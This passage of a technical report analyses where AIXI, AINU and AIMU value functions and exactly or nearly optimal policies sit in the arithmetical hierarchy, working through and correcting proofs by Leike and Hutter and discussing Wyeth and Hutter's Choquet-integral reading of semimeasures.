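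$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \sum_{e} \frac{\nu(hae)}{\nu(h)} \big(\gamma_t r_t + \Gamma_{t+1} V_\nu^\pi(hae)\big),$$

where $hae$ is the history $h$ followed by action $a$ and percept $e$.

The iterative value W looks ahead to step $m$, adds up the rewards in every history that gets that far, and then lets $m$ grow:

$$W_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t\,\nu(h)} \lim_{m \to \infty} \sum_{h'} \big(\gamma_t r_t + \ldots + \gamma_m r_m\big)\, \nu(h'),$$

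where $h'$ now runs over extensions to $m$ steps. A history that ends after step 10 drops out of the sum for every larger $m$, and its ten rewards drop out with it. Leike and Hutter explain W as the natural adaptation of minimax search, in which a game-playing program looks a certain number of moves ahead and scores the positions it finds there. In an environment that never ends, the probabilities of all continuations of a history add up to the probability of the history, so V and W agree. The choice between them therefore makes no difference to AIMU, only to AINU and AIXI.

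Leike and Hutter illustrate the difference with an environment that offers two actions at the first step. Action α pays 1, and then the environment ends. Action β pays a small reward ε, and the environment continues for ever without paying anything more. Let the first discount weight be 1/2 and let ε be 0.1, and leave out the common factor $1/\Gamma_1$:

| First action | V | W |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0 |
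| β | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 | 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 |

W gives α the value 0 because no history that starts with α reaches step 2. An agent that maximises W takes β and receives a tenth of the reward it could have had. With a small enough ε, the loss comes arbitrarily close to the whole reward.

Leike and Hutter say that W "conditions on surviving forever", but this is only loosely true. Suppose an action gives a reward of 1 at the first step, after which the environment ends with probability 0.99 and otherwise continues without further reward. Strict conditioning would divide by the probability of survival and give 0.5, the same as V. W gives 0.005, because it counts no reward from the present step onwards if the environment ends.

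W also counts rewards only from the present step onwards, so the plan with the highest W can change as the agent proceeds. Let the weights be $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, and let the first step give a reward of 1 whatever the agent does. At the second step the agent can play safe, receiving 0 and continuing for ever with no further reward, or gamble. The gamble ends the environment with probability 1/2 and otherwise gives a reward of 1, after which all rewards are 0. Before the first step, the plan to play safe has a W of 0.5 and the plan to gamble has a W of ½ × (0.5 + 0.25) = 0.375. After the first step, the reward already received no longer counts, so playing safe is worth 0 and gambling is worth more than 0. No policy attains the highest W both before and after the first step. One can still define an agent that takes, after each history, the action with the highest W from that point on, and Leike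 and Hutter's proofs use this rule. V never produces such reversals, because its recursive equation uses the later value unchanged when computing the earlier one.

### Why a program can converge to V

The optimal value $V^*_\nu(h)$ is the highest V that any policy attains after $h$. To compute it, first consider only the rewards up to step $m$. The best expected sum of these, multiplied by ν(h), is

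$$N_m(h) = \max_{a} \sum_{e} \big[\gamma_t r_t\, \nu(hae) + N_m(hae)\big],$$

with $N_m(h) = 0$ once $h$ already has $m$ steps. Then

$$V^*_\nu(h) = \frac{\lim_{m\to\infty} N_m(h)}{\Gamma_t\,\nu(h)}.$$

(Leike and Hutter print a formula with all the rewards inside the innermost sum. Read literally, it counts an early reward once for every possible continuation. Their argument needs the nested form.)

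The numerator never falls as the horizon $m$ grows, because each further step adds a non-negative reward. For a fixed $m$, the numerator depends on finitely many probabilities, and a program can compute nondecreasing lower bounds for each of them. Sums, maxima and products of non-negative numbers never fall when those numbers increase. A program can therefore extend the horizon and improve the bounds at the same time, producing values that converge to the numerator from below, so the numerator is lower semicomputable.

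The denominator $\Gamma_t\,\nu(h)$ is lower semicomputable too, since a program can add up more of the discount weights while it improves its lower bound on $\nu(h)$. For $\xi$ the denominator is never 0 before the end of the lifetime, because one environment in the mixture picks percepts uniformly at random, which gives every history positive probability. If an environment gives $h$ probability 0, the value after $h$ is undefined, but it is never needed. The quotient of the two approximations therefore converges, as it did for conditional M, so $V^*_\nu$ is limit computable.

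The estimates can fall as well as rise. Suppose a program has so far found a probability of 0.1 for the history $h$, all of it from hypotheses on which every later reward is 1. Its estimate of the value is 1. If it then finds another 0.3 from hypotheses on which every later reward is 0, the estimate drops to 0.1/0.4 = 0.25. This can't happen before the first step, because the empty history has probability 1. Apart from the constant factor $1/\Gamma_1$, the value is then just the numerator, which is Σ1. As with Solomonoff's prior M, dividing by the probability of the past raises the level in the arithmetical hierarchy.

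### The extra quantifier in W

Let $F_m(h)$ be the highest value that any policy achieves for the sum in W's definition with horizon $m$. The optimal W is the limit of $F_m(h)$ as $m$ grows, divided by the same denominator as before. Each $F_m(h)$ is again lower semicomputable, but the sequence can fall as $m$ grows, because a longer horizon adds rewards but also removes every history that ends before reaching it.

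Let $\varphi(m,k)$ be lower bounds that rise to $F_m(h)$ as $k$ grows, and for a rational number $q \geq 0$ let $\psi(\ell)$ be lower bounds that rise to $q\,\Gamma_t\,\nu(h)$. Then

$$W^*_\nu(h) \geq q \iff \forall \delta > 0\ \forall \ell\ \forall m_0\ \exists m \geq m_0\ \exists k:\ \varphi(m,k) > \psi(\ell) - \delta.$$

This is a Π2 definition. Leike and Hutter's formula for $W^*_\nu(h) > q$ has no δ and, like their formula for the measure mixture, can be wrong only when the value is exactly $q$.

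The extra quantifier is "for all $m_0$". To confirm that the numerator of V exceeds a given number, we only need to find one horizon and one stage of the approximation at which the lower bound exceeds that number, since nothing later can undo this. For W, an ending at any later step can undo such a confirmation, so the condition has to hold at arbitrarily distant horizons.

A machine with a halting oracle can approximate W from above. For a given $m$, it assigns each history that reaches step $m$ its rewards so far plus $\Gamma_{m+1}$, the most that later rewards could add, and finds the best policy under these values. When $m$ grows by 1, the actual reward at the new step replaces its maximum and some histories may end, so the result can only stay the same or fall. It converges to the numerator of W because $\Gamma_{m+1}$ tends to 0. The machine has no matching lower bounds because it has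 no bound on how much probability will be lost when histories end later.

W is not limit computable in general. Let A again be a Π2 set that isn't Δ2, and consider an environment that ignores the agent's actions. It first displays a number $n$ through its observations, choosing $n$ with probability $2^{-n-1}$ and giving no reward. Then it runs the same searches as the program $p_n$ in the proof about $\overline{M}$, which all succeed exactly when $n$ is in A, and gives a reward of 1 after each success. If a search never succeeds, no further percept arrives. Leike calls such a stretch of rewards "conditional heaven" and uses it in his hardness proofs. Once the agent has seen $n$, W is 1 if $n$ is in A and 0 if it isn't. Computable guesses that converged to W would therefore decide A in the limit, which is impossible because A isn't Δ2.

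In the same environment, later searches affect V less. With weights $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$, if three searches succeed and the fourth runs for ever, V is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. If the first failure comes at the thousandth search, V is only $2^{-999}$ less than 1. A program that runs the searches can therefore converge to V without ever determining whether the rewards continue for ever. W is 0 in both examples but would be 1 if every search succeeded, so computing W requires determining whether any search fails, however late.

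For a fixed computable policy, this lower bound extends to the mixture ξ on every universal machine, by the same subtraction used earlier for the measure mixture $\overline{M}$. Assume that $\gamma_1 > 0$. With positive weight, ξ contains an environment that gives reward 1 at the first step and 0 afterwards, and that continues forever with probability α, the number whose binary digits encode A. Before the first step, this environment's W is $\gamma_1 α/\Gamma_1$ under every policy. For a fixed policy, the mixture's W before the first step is the weighted sum of its environments' W's, up to a constant factor. If this sum were limit computable, subtracting the other environments' share would again let a machine with a halting oracle compute the digits of α.

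With a fixed finite lifetime $m$, the limit in the definition of W disappears. W is then $F_m(h)$ divided by $\Gamma_t\,\nu(h)$, a quotient of two lower semicomputable functions, so it is limit computable. The look-ahead has to stop at $m$, as it does in Leike and Hutter's proof. Setting the later discount weights to 0 but keeping the limit would still let endings after the lifetime cancel rewards from before it. Even with a finite lifetime, the agent makes the bad choice in the two-action example. With a lifetime of two steps and weight 1 on each, α still has a W of 0 and β has 0.1 (again without the common factor), because a history that begins with α doesn't reach the second step.

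### Is lost probability an ending?

V and W differ in how they count rewards before an ending, but both treat lost probability as a chance that the environment ends. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) question this interpretation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They study agents that maximise a utility function on whole histories instead of a sum of rewards. Such a function must assign a value to a history even if the agent's hypotheses predict only its beginning.

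On the first reading, lost probability is a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter show that a semimeasure then corresponds to exactly one ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite histories together. For the earlier program that prints 0 and then, with equal chances, either prints 1 for ever or gets stuck, this measure gives probability 1/2 to the finite string 0 and 1/2 to the infinite sequence 0111…. Expected utility is an ordinary average if every finite history has a utility. When utility is a sum of rewards, the obvious choice for a finite history is the sum received so far, which gives V.

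On the second reading, lost probability represents ignorance. A hypothesis that stops making predictions has failed as a predictor, but the world may well go on. The semimeasure then represents a credal set, which is the set of all probability measures obtained by distributing the missing probability over the possible continuations. In the example, half of the probability is fixed on 0111…, and the other half may go to any infinite sequences that begin with 0. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a post about the paper, Wyeth writes that he doesn't think the death reading "has been sufficiently justified".

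To attach one number to a credal set, Wyeth and Hutter use an integral that Gustave Choquet introduced in 1954. For a utility $u$ that is never negative, it is

$$\int_0^\infty \nu(u \geq b)\, db.$$

For an ordinary probability measure, this integral is the usual expected value. For a semimeasure, probability lost after a finite history counts towards the event "$u$ is at least $b$" only if every continuation of that history has utility at least $b$. So the integral assigns the lost probability to the worst continuation. It equals the lowest expected utility over all the measures in the credal set, so an agent that maximises it prepares for the worst case.

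If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the Choquet integral of the discounted reward sum equals V. The worst continuation then gives reward 0 forever, which adds nothing to the sum, just as if the sequence had ended. The two readings therefore give the same value for a standard AIXI agent.

They come apart when 0 isn't a possible reward. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment with two actions, 1 and 2. An action pays its own number as a reward, but each time the agent chooses action 2, the environment ends with probability 1/2 before paying. The weights are $\gamma_t = 2^{-t}$. (These rewards exceed 1, but halving them would halve all the values below and change nothing else.) A policy that always takes action 1 has the value 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 1. A policy that always takes action 2 receives its $t$-th reward with probability $2^{-t}$, so its value is

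$$V = \sum_{t=1}^\infty 2^{-t} \cdot 2 \cdot 2^{-t} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

V therefore ranks the cautious policy higher. Wyeth and Hutter point out that the Choquet integral for action 2 is larger than 2/3, because the lowest possible reward is 1. It is large enough to reverse the ranking. The environment fails at step $t$ with probability $2^{-t}$, and from then on the worst continuation gives reward 1 at each step, which is worth $2^{-(t-1)}$. Over all $t$, this adds $\sum_t 2^{-t} \cdot 2^{-(t-1)} = 2/3$, bringing the integral to 4/3.

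| Policy | V | W | Choquet, possible rewards 1 and 2 | Choquet, possible rewards 0, 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

The last two columns differ only because one of them allows a reward that the environment never gives. If lost probability means ignorance, the pessimistic value depends on which rewards the agent regards as possible, and adding a possible reward can turn a good gamble into a bad one. Wyeth and Hutter concede that this reading doesn't by itself justify pessimism, and they suggest looking for a well-founded way to normalise the probabilities instead. They also know of no strong arguments that lost probability tends to coincide with a chance of death.

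### Lower bounds on value, and what negative rewards do to them

The Choquet value is also low in the hierarchy. Suppose the utility function is non-negative, lower semicomputable and continuous, meaning that enough initial steps of any infinite history determine its utility to within any given margin. Wyeth and Hutter state that the optimal Choquet value before the first step is then lower semicomputable for every lower semicomputable environment. Their argument replaces the utility of each history with the lowest utility among all continuations of its first $n$ steps, which a program can approximate from below. The program improves these bounds for increasing $n$ and for all deterministic policies in parallel, and keeps the highest value found so far. The paper gives only this outline, and Wyeth's post describes the paper as an early conference paper without complete proofs. For discounted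 non-negative rewards, the earlier argument about the numerator of V proves the same result.

Continuity matters because without it there may be no optimal policy to evaluate. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, rewards are not discounted, and the agent receives a single reward of $1 - 1/t$, where $t$ is the first step at which it takes a certain action. The agent can always get a larger reward by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever, so no policy is optimal.

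As with V, dividing by the probability of the past often destroys lower semicomputability. Wyeth and Hutter note that an agent doesn't need to divide. After a history $h$, it can maximise the integral over histories that begin with $h$, since dividing all the candidates by the same number wouldn't change their order. They also say that the better level doesn't directly improve Leike and Hutter's results on nearly optimal policies, for which limit computability is enough, though it can help prove that AIXItl, a computable version of AIXI, converges.

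The link between V and the Choquet integral fails when rewards can be negative, because ending the interaction leaves the reward sum unchanged, while the worst continuation lowers it further. One example is a family of environments, one for each number $n$, with possible rewards −1 and 0 and weights $2^{-t}$. Environment $n$ runs program $n$ and produces nothing until the program halts. After that, it gives reward −1 once and 0 forever.

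| Program $n$ | V | Choquet value |
|---|---|---|
| halts | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| never halts | 0 | −1 |

No program can approximate V from below here. If one could, its lower bounds would rise above −1/2 exactly when program $n$ never halts, and the halting problem would be decidable. A program can approximate the Choquet value from below by starting at −1 and moving up to −1/2 if program $n$ halts.

Negative rewards can also change which policy V favours. V treats an ending as a reward of 0 forever, so an agent that receives only negative rewards does better by causing the ending. Wyeth and Hutter cite Jarryd Martin, Tom Everitt and Hutter, who studied this suicidal behaviour in 2016. Subtracting 2 from both rewards in the perilous environment produces it. Always taking action 1 is then worth −1 and always taking action 2 is worth 0, so V now favours the dangerous policy. In an environment that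 never ends, subtracting a constant from every reward would not change the ranking of policies.

### Rewards of both signs

V remains limit computable when rewards can be negative, although its numerator may fall as the horizon grows. Leike and Hutter prove this only for non-negative rewards, and the argument below is this report's own.

Let all rewards lie between −1 and 1. Under any policy, the rewards after step $m$ change the expected discounted sum by at most $\Gamma_{m+1}$, whatever their signs. Endings don't weaken this bound, because a reward that never arrives contributes 0 to V. Leike proves the bound for rewards between 0 and 1, and his proof needs only a limit on their size. It follows that

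$$\left| V^*_\nu(h) - \frac{N_m(h)}{\Gamma_t\,\nu(h)} \right| \leq \frac{\Gamma_{m+1}}{\Gamma_t}.$$

A machine with a halting oracle can now compute $V^*_\nu(h)$ to within, say, 0.02. It first finds an $m$ for which the right-hand side is below 0.01. With the weights $0.9^t$, looking 44 steps ahead is enough. $N_m(h)$ depends on finitely many probabilities. The machine can approximate each of them, as well as $\Gamma_t$ and ν(h), to any accuracy, so it can calculate the quotient with an error below 0.01. A smaller total error requires only a longer horizon and more accurate approximations.

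An ordinary program can replace the oracle with the stand-in described earlier, which answers "halts" only for programs that have already halted. For each margin of error, the program's guess at the value eventually stops changing. To combine these guesses, the program outputs at each stage the guess with the smallest margin that is consistent with all the guesses with larger margins. Once the guesses for a given margin and all larger margins have settled, the output's error is at most a constant multiple of that margin, so the output converges to $V^*_\nu(h)$.

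Approximating V from below therefore requires non-negative rewards, but converging to it does not. The tail bound doesn't help with converging to W, because an ending after step $m$ can cancel rewards from before step $m$, and $\Gamma_{m+1}$ doesn't limit that loss.

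## How hard is it to choose exactly the best action?

A program can converge to the recursive value V, but an agent has to turn values into actions. An exactly optimal policy must never take the second-best action, even if that action is worse by only one part in a billion. This requirement makes the policy harder to compute than the values. As in Leike and Hutter's lower bounds, we assume that there are two actions, α and β, and that $\Gamma_t$ is positive for every $t$, so some discount weight always remains.

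### Why no version of AIXI is computable

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable whichever universal machine fixes its weights. Suppose, for contradiction, that some computable policy π is optimal for the mixture ξ. A program can then work out what π would do next, so we can build an environment μ that pays an agent only for disagreeing with π:

$$r_k = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the actions } a_1, \ldots, a_k \text{ all agree with } π, \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

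The observations in μ are always the same. One deviation earns a reward of 1 at that step and every later step. Since μ is computable and never ends, it is one of the environments in ξ and has a positive prior weight $w_\mu$.

When π acts in μ, it always takes the action π prescribes, so it receives reward 0 at every step. Let $h_t$ be the history this produces before step $t$. We compare the value under ξ of deviating from π at step $t$ with the value of continuing to follow it.

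The value of a policy in a mixture is the average of its values in the component environments, each weighted by its prior weight times the probability it gave to the history, divided by the mixture's own probability for that history. For μ this posterior weight is

$$w_\mu\,\frac{\mu(h_t)}{\xi(h_t)} = \frac{w_\mu}{\xi(h_t)} \geq w_\mu,$$

because μ gave the percepts in $h_t$ probability 1 and ξ gave them at most 1. Deviating has value 1 in μ and at least 0 in every other environment. Under ξ, deviating is therefore worth at least $w_\mu$, however large $t$ is.

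The value of carrying on comes from the on-policy value convergence theorem. For every environment μ in the mixture and every policy π,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_t) - V_\mu^\pi(h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty$$

with probability 1 when π acts in μ. Here $V_\mu^\pi(h_t)$ is always 0, so $V_\xi^\pi(h_t)$ tends to 0 and at some step falls below $w_\mu$. If $w_\mu$ is $2^{-500}$, this may take an extremely long time, but it happens. At that step deviating is worth more than following π, so π isn't optimal for ξ after all.

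Leike proves the theorem in this form in his thesis and notes that Hutter's 2005 book has a weaker version, with convergence in mean. The case needed here has a short proof, similar to the proof that M learns every computable sequence. As $t$ grows, $\xi(h_t)$ never increases and stays at or above $w_\mu$, so it converges to some $c > 0$. Under ξ, the probability that π receives 0 forever after $h_t$ is $c/\xi(h_t)$, which tends to 1. All other continuations together can add at most $1 - c/\xi(h_t)$ to the value, which tends to 0.

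"On-policy" means the theorem covers only the policy the agent is following. Leike and Hutter explain the contradiction by saying that AIXI can learn μ and so will eventually take the action that leads to the rewards. But AIXI can't learn about those rewards from the history $h_t$. An environment that gives reward 0 whatever the agent does predicts the same percepts along $h_t$, so μ never gains weight relative to it. Instead, the value of carrying on shrinks until even a very small chance of a reward of 1 forever is worth more.

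The same construction doesn't work against the real AIXI. If we build μ from AIXI's true, uncomputable policy, then by the proof μ can't be one of the lower semicomputable environments in ξ, so μ has no prior weight.

Leike and Hutter add that the proof also holds for iterative AIXI, which maximises W instead of V. The plan with the highest W can change as the agent proceeds, so one has to rule out that the agent always plans to deviate later and never does. Such changes of plan come from rewards already received, which a later ending could cancel. They do not arise in $h_t$ because it contains no positive rewards.

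### What ties do to converging guesses

We can find an upper bound for AIXI by starting with a program whose estimates converge to the values of both actions after a history $h$. If the values differ, outputting the action with the higher current estimate gives the right action from some stage on. If they are equal, the output may never settle. For example, if the estimate for α is always 0.5 while the estimates for β are 0.6, 0.49, 0.501, 0.4999 and so on, the program switches at every stage, even though either action would be correct. It can't safely stop at α once the estimates are close, because β may turn out to be better by less than the current gap.

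Leike and Hutter fix an order of preference among the actions for breaking ties. The policy takes action $a$ after $h$ exactly when

- $V^*(ha) > V^*(ha')$ for every action $a'$ that comes before $a$ in the order, and
- $V^*(ha) \geq V^*(ha')$ for every action $a'$ that comes after it,

where $V^*(ha)$ is the highest value attainable after taking $a$. If the value function is Δn, the strict inequalities are Σn and the others are Πn. A machine with an oracle for a Σn-complete set can check all of them, so the policy is Δ(n+1). Ties therefore cost at most one level.

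The value function V is limit computable for AINU and AIXI, so their optimal policies are Δ3. The iterative value function W is Π2 and therefore Δ3, so the optimal policies for the iterative versions of both agents are Δ4. If the lifetime is fixed and finite, W is also limit computable, and the iterative agents' optimal policies are Δ3.

For AIMU, the environment μ is a computable probability measure, so the truncated look-ahead used earlier for rewards of both signs needs no oracle, and V itself is computable. This puts AIMU in Δ2. An algorithm can converge to its actions by computing all the values more and more accurately, crossing out any action that turns out to be strictly worse than another, and always outputting the first remaining action in the order of preference. With n actions, the output changes at most n − 1 times.

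### A computable environment without a computable optimal policy

Leike and Hutter give no lower bound for exact AIMU, but a standard argument from computability theory shows that the Δ2 bound can't be improved to Δ1 for every computable environment. The argument uses an environment that first displays a number $n$, chosen with probability $2^{-n-1}$, and then lets the agent choose between α and β. After the choice, the environment runs program $n$ on input $n$, one computation step per time step. The reward is 0 until the program halts. After that, it is 1 at every step if the program output 0 and the agent chose α, or if the program output 1 and the agent chose β. Otherwise it stays 0. The environment is computable and never ends.

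Suppose some computable policy π were optimal here. We could then write a program that, on input $n$, outputs 1 if π takes α after receiving $n$, and outputs 0 if π takes β. Let $d$ be this program's own number. If π takes α after receiving $d$, program $d$ outputs 1 on input $d$, so only β gives a reward. If π takes β, the program outputs 0, so only α gives a reward. In both cases π takes the unrewarded action, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal.

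A different tie-breaking rule wouldn't help, because the two actions aren't tied after $d$. The difficulty still comes from the ties that occur when program $n$ never halts. Both actions are then worth 0, so either is correct, but no program can recognise all these cases. Every computable rule for handling them therefore also chooses the wrong action in some cases where the values differ.

### The environment that makes AINU Π2-hard

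In environments that may end, choosing exactly the best action can be as hard as answering any Π2 question. Leike and Hutter start from an arbitrary Π2 set $A$. This means there is a computable test $S$ such that $n$ is in $A$ exactly when, for every $i$, there is a $k$ for which $S(n,i,k)$ holds. For each $i$ they define an environment $\rho_i$ as follows.

1. It flips a fair coin at each step and displays 1 until the coin first tells it to display 0. The number of ones is $n$. All rewards so far are 0.
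2. The agent takes α or β.
3. After β, every reward is 1. After α, the environment searches for a $k$ that passes the test $S(n,i,k)$. If it finds one, every reward from then on is 1. If there is none, no further percept arrives.

The search takes no time steps from the agent's point of view, because the next percept doesn't come until the search succeeds. Each $\rho_i$ is lower semicomputable, because a program can set the probability of a percept after α to 0 and raise it once the search succeeds.

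The agent acts in the mixture $\nu = \sum_i 2^{-i-1}\rho_i$, with $i$ starting at 0. Everything up to the choice looks the same in all the $\rho_i$, so the history gives no information about $i$. Once the agent has seen $n$, the two values are

$$V(\beta) = 1, \qquad V(\alpha) = \sum_{i:\ \text{search } i \text{ succeeds}} 2^{-i-1}.$$

If every search succeeds, V(α) is also 1 and the actions tie. If any search fails, α is worse. For example, if only the search for $i = 20$ fails, the values differ by $2^{-21}$, about one part in two million. If ties are broken in favor of α, the optimal policy takes α after seeing $n$ exactly when $n$ is in A. A can be any Π2 set, including a Π2-complete one. No Π2-complete set is limit computable, so this policy isn't either.

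The values in this example are easy to approximate. V(β) is known, and a program that runs all the searches produces lower bounds that rise to V(α). The only difficulty is determining whether V(α) is exactly 1 or slightly less.

But the proof depends on the rule that α wins ties. β is always worth 1, the highest possible value, so the policy that takes β after every history is optimal in ν, and it is computable. Leike and Hutter call the tie-breaking rule irrelevant, which is true for the rewards the agent receives but not for the complexity of its policy. Their theorem shows that one particular optimal policy is Π2-hard. It leaves open whether there are environments in which no optimal policy can be computed by converging guesses.

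There are, and one can find them by moving the argument about program $d$ up one level. Number the machines that have a halting oracle. Let $A_0$ be the set of $n$ for which machine $n$ outputs 0 on input $n$, and $A_1$ the set for which it outputs 1. Both sets are Σ2, so "$n$ is not in $A_0$" and "$n$ is not in $A_1$" are Π2 statements, each with its own computable test. Change $\rho_i$ so that both actions lead to a search:

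| Action | Search uses the test for | Value after seeing $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| α | "$n$ is not in $A_1$" | 1 if $n$ is not in $A_1$, otherwise less than 1 |
| β | "$n$ is not in $A_0$" | 1 if $n$ is not in $A_0$, otherwise less than 1 |

An optimal policy must take α if machine $n$ outputs 0 and β if it outputs 1, and it is free to choose in all other cases. If such a policy were limit computable, a machine with a halting oracle could compute it and output 1 on input $n$ when the policy takes α and 0 when it takes β. When this machine is given its own number, the policy takes α where the optimal action is β, or β where the optimal action is α, which is the same contradiction as with program $d$. So no optimal policy is limit computable in this environment, however ties are broken.

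### One more quantifier for the iterative agent

With W in place of V, Leike and Hutter encode any Σ3 set A, where $n$ is in A exactly when there is an $i$ such that for every $j$ there is a $k$ with $S(n,i,j,k)$. The environments again display $n$ and offer a choice between α and β. This time α gives reward 0 forever. After β, environment $\rho_i$ searches for such a $k$ for each $j$ in turn and gives reward 1 after each successful search, so the rewards continue forever only if the search succeeds for every $j$.

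So β has a positive W in $\rho_i$ exactly when all the searches succeed. In the mixture over all $i$, β has a positive W exactly when they all succeed for at least one $i$, which means that $n$ is in A. Since α has a W of 0 and ties go to α, the agent takes β exactly when $n$ is in A.

In the definition of A, "there is an $i$" comes from the mixture in the agent's problem, "for every $j$" from the requirement that the environment never end, and "there is a $k$" from each single search. Under V, "for every $j$" would have no effect on the choice, because a single successful search would already give β a positive value, which would stay positive even if later searches failed.

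The rule for ties matters here too. β is never worse than α, so always taking β is optimal according to W as well.

### The levels of exactly optimal policies

The following table combines the results of the 2015 paper and the journal paper.

| Agent | Value | Upper bound | Lower bound | Lower bound proved for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIMU | V or W | Δ2 | none given | – |
| AINU | V | Δ3 | Π2-hard | one constructed environment |
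| AIXI | V | Δ3 | not computable | every universal machine |
| AIXI | V | Δ3 | Σ1-hard | a specially built machine |
| AINU | W | Δ4 | Σ3-hard | one constructed environment |
| AIXI | W | Δ4 | not computable | every universal machine |
| AIXI | W | Δ4 | Π2-hard | a specially built machine |
| AINU | W, finite lifetime | Δ3 | Π2-hard | one constructed environment |
| AIXI | W, finite lifetime | Δ3 | Σ1-hard | a specially built machine |

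The levels listed for V in the 2015 paper are the same with or without a finite lifetime. The bounds for specially built machines come from theorems about nearly optimal policies, and these theorems also cover exactly optimal policies.

### Is AIXI limit computable?

Leike and Hutter state in the abstracts of both papers that AIXI is not limit computable, and Leike repeats this in the abstract of his thesis. The theorems support this claim for some definitions of AIXI but not for others.

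In the 2015 paper, Leike and Hutter use "AIXI" mainly for the agent that maximises W. They prove that this agent is Π2-hard on a specially built machine. A Π2-hard policy can't be Δ2, so iterative AIXI is not limit computable on that machine. They attribute the result to ties and to W's dependence on surviving forever, but their proof for AIXI uses only the second. The Π2 bound already holds for nearly optimal policies, which don't have to resolve ties.

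For the journal paper, Leike and Hutter rewrote the theory in terms of V, which they call "arguably the correct one". They kept the statement in the abstract but now attribute it to ties alone. For exact AIXI with V, however, their table lists only Σ1-hardness, on a specially built machine. This bound rules out a computable policy but not a limit computable one, since the halting problem is both Σ1-hard and limit computable. Their Π2 bound for V concerns AINU in the environment ν described above, and AIXI doesn't act in ν.

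The 2015 paper also contains a slip in its introduction to the lower bounds, where Leike and Hutter write that AIMU has to solve Σ3-hard problems. This would contradict their own proof that AIMU is Δ2, and the theorem they cite there is about AINU.

It isn't obvious how to carry the bound for AINU over to AIXI. The mixture ξ contains ν, but also infinitely many other environments. Their contributions to the values of α and β will usually differ, and even a tiny difference breaks the exact ties the proof relies on. If ξ had ties after only finitely many histories, exact AIXI with V would be limit computable, because a program could store a correct action for each of those histories and compare converging estimates of the action values after all others.

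### A machine on which exact AIXI is not limit computable

We can build a special machine that preserves the ties, and the abstract's statement then holds for V as well. Leike and Hutter don't give this argument, but like their proof about the measure mixture $\overline{M}$, it uses a mirrored copy of the old machine to cancel unwanted contributions.

Leike notes that one can define ξ in the same way as M, by feeding random bits to a universal machine U that also receives the agent's actions and prints percepts. Build a new machine U′ that looks at the beginning of its random input:

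- If the input begins with 1, U′ generates percepts according to ν.
- If it begins with 00, U′ runs U on the rest.
- If it begins with 01, U′ runs U on the rest but exchanges α and β at one step, the one right after the first observation of 0.

The prefix 00 again makes U′ universal. Its mixture is

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac14\,\xi + \tfrac14\,\tilde\xi,$$

where $\tilde\xi$ is ξ with the two actions exchanged at that step.

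Let $h$ be a history in which the agent has just seen $n$ ones and a zero, with no rewards. Taking α now has the same consequences in ξ as taking β has in $\tilde\xi$, and vice versa. In the sum of the two, α and β are therefore interchangeable, and the best plan after α is worth exactly as much as the best plan after β. In ν, the rewards after this choice don't depend on any later action, so the agent can choose its later actions for the sake of ξ and $\tilde\xi$ without losing anything in ν. The equal contributions cancel, which leaves

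$$V^*_{\xi'}(h\alpha) - V^*_{\xi'}(h\beta) = \frac{\nu(h)}{2\,\xi'(h)}\,\big(V^*_\nu(h\alpha) - V^*_\nu(h\beta)\big).$$

Because the factor in front is positive, AIXI on U′ prefers α after $h$ exactly when AINU does, and the two actions tie for AIXI exactly when they tie for AINU.

With Leike and Hutter's ν, exact AIXI on U′ is Π2-hard if ties are broken in favor of α. With the version of ν in which both actions lead to a search, no optimal policy for ξ′ is limit computable, however ties are broken. W is additive in the same way, so iterative AIXI is Σ3-hard on a similar machine that uses the environments from the Σ3 proof, again if ties are broken in favor of α.

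Leike and Hutter leave open whether some universal mixture produces infinitely many ties in iterative AIXI, and whether some universal mixture produces only finitely many. The mixture $\tfrac12\xi + \tfrac12\tilde\xi$ produces infinitely many, since α and β tie after every history that ends with the first observation of 0. The second question remains open, and so does the exact level of AIXI on an arbitrary universal machine. For V, the proofs place this level above Δ1 and no higher than Δ3.

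## What changes if a nearly best action is enough?

Choosing exactly the best action is hard because the agent has to recognise ties. An agent that may lose a little value can skip this task. A policy π is ε-optimal in an environment ν if it comes within ε of the best value after every history:

$$V^*_\nu(h) - V^\pi_\nu(h) < \varepsilon \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

For every universal machine and every ε > 0, some ε-optimal policy for AIXI is limit computable. Leike and Hutter call this the main result of their 2015 paper. The result applies to the recursive value V. Leike notes in his thesis that it holds for any weights in ξ that a program can approximate from below.

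The word "some" is necessary because in an environment that ignores the agent's actions, every policy is optimal, including policies outside the arithmetical hierarchy.

### Rounding the values to a grid

Leike and Hutter prove the result by replacing exact values with points on a grid. Let ε = 1/k for a whole number k, and let the grid be 0, ε/2, ε, 3ε/2 and so on up to 1. For each action $a$, the policy takes the lowest grid point that is less than ε/2 away from $V^*(ha)$. It then picks the action with the highest grid point, breaking ties by a fixed order of preference. Searching the grid adds no quantifier, because there are finitely many combinations of grid points. They conclude that the policy has the same Δ level as the value function, which is Δ2 for V.

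In effect, the policy rounds each value down to a multiple of ε/2. With ε = 0.1, values of 0.87 and 0.86 both become 0.85, so the policy takes whichever of the two actions comes first in the order. The chosen action's value is always less than ε/2 below the best action's value.

But rounding down brings the old difficulty back, because a value may lie exactly on a grid point or just below it. Take the environment ν that makes AINU Π2-hard. There β is always worth 1, and α is worth 1 exactly when $n$ is in the Π2 set A. The number 1 is on every grid. If $n$ is in A, both actions keep the value 1 and α wins the tie. If not, the value of α rounds down to 1 − ε/2 or less, and the policy takes β. The rounded policy thus answers the same Π2 questions as exact AINU, so it isn't limit computable. The faulty step is the claim that "$V^*(ha)$ is less than ε/2 away from q" is a Δ2 statement. (This objection,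 and the counterexample and repair below, are this report's own.)

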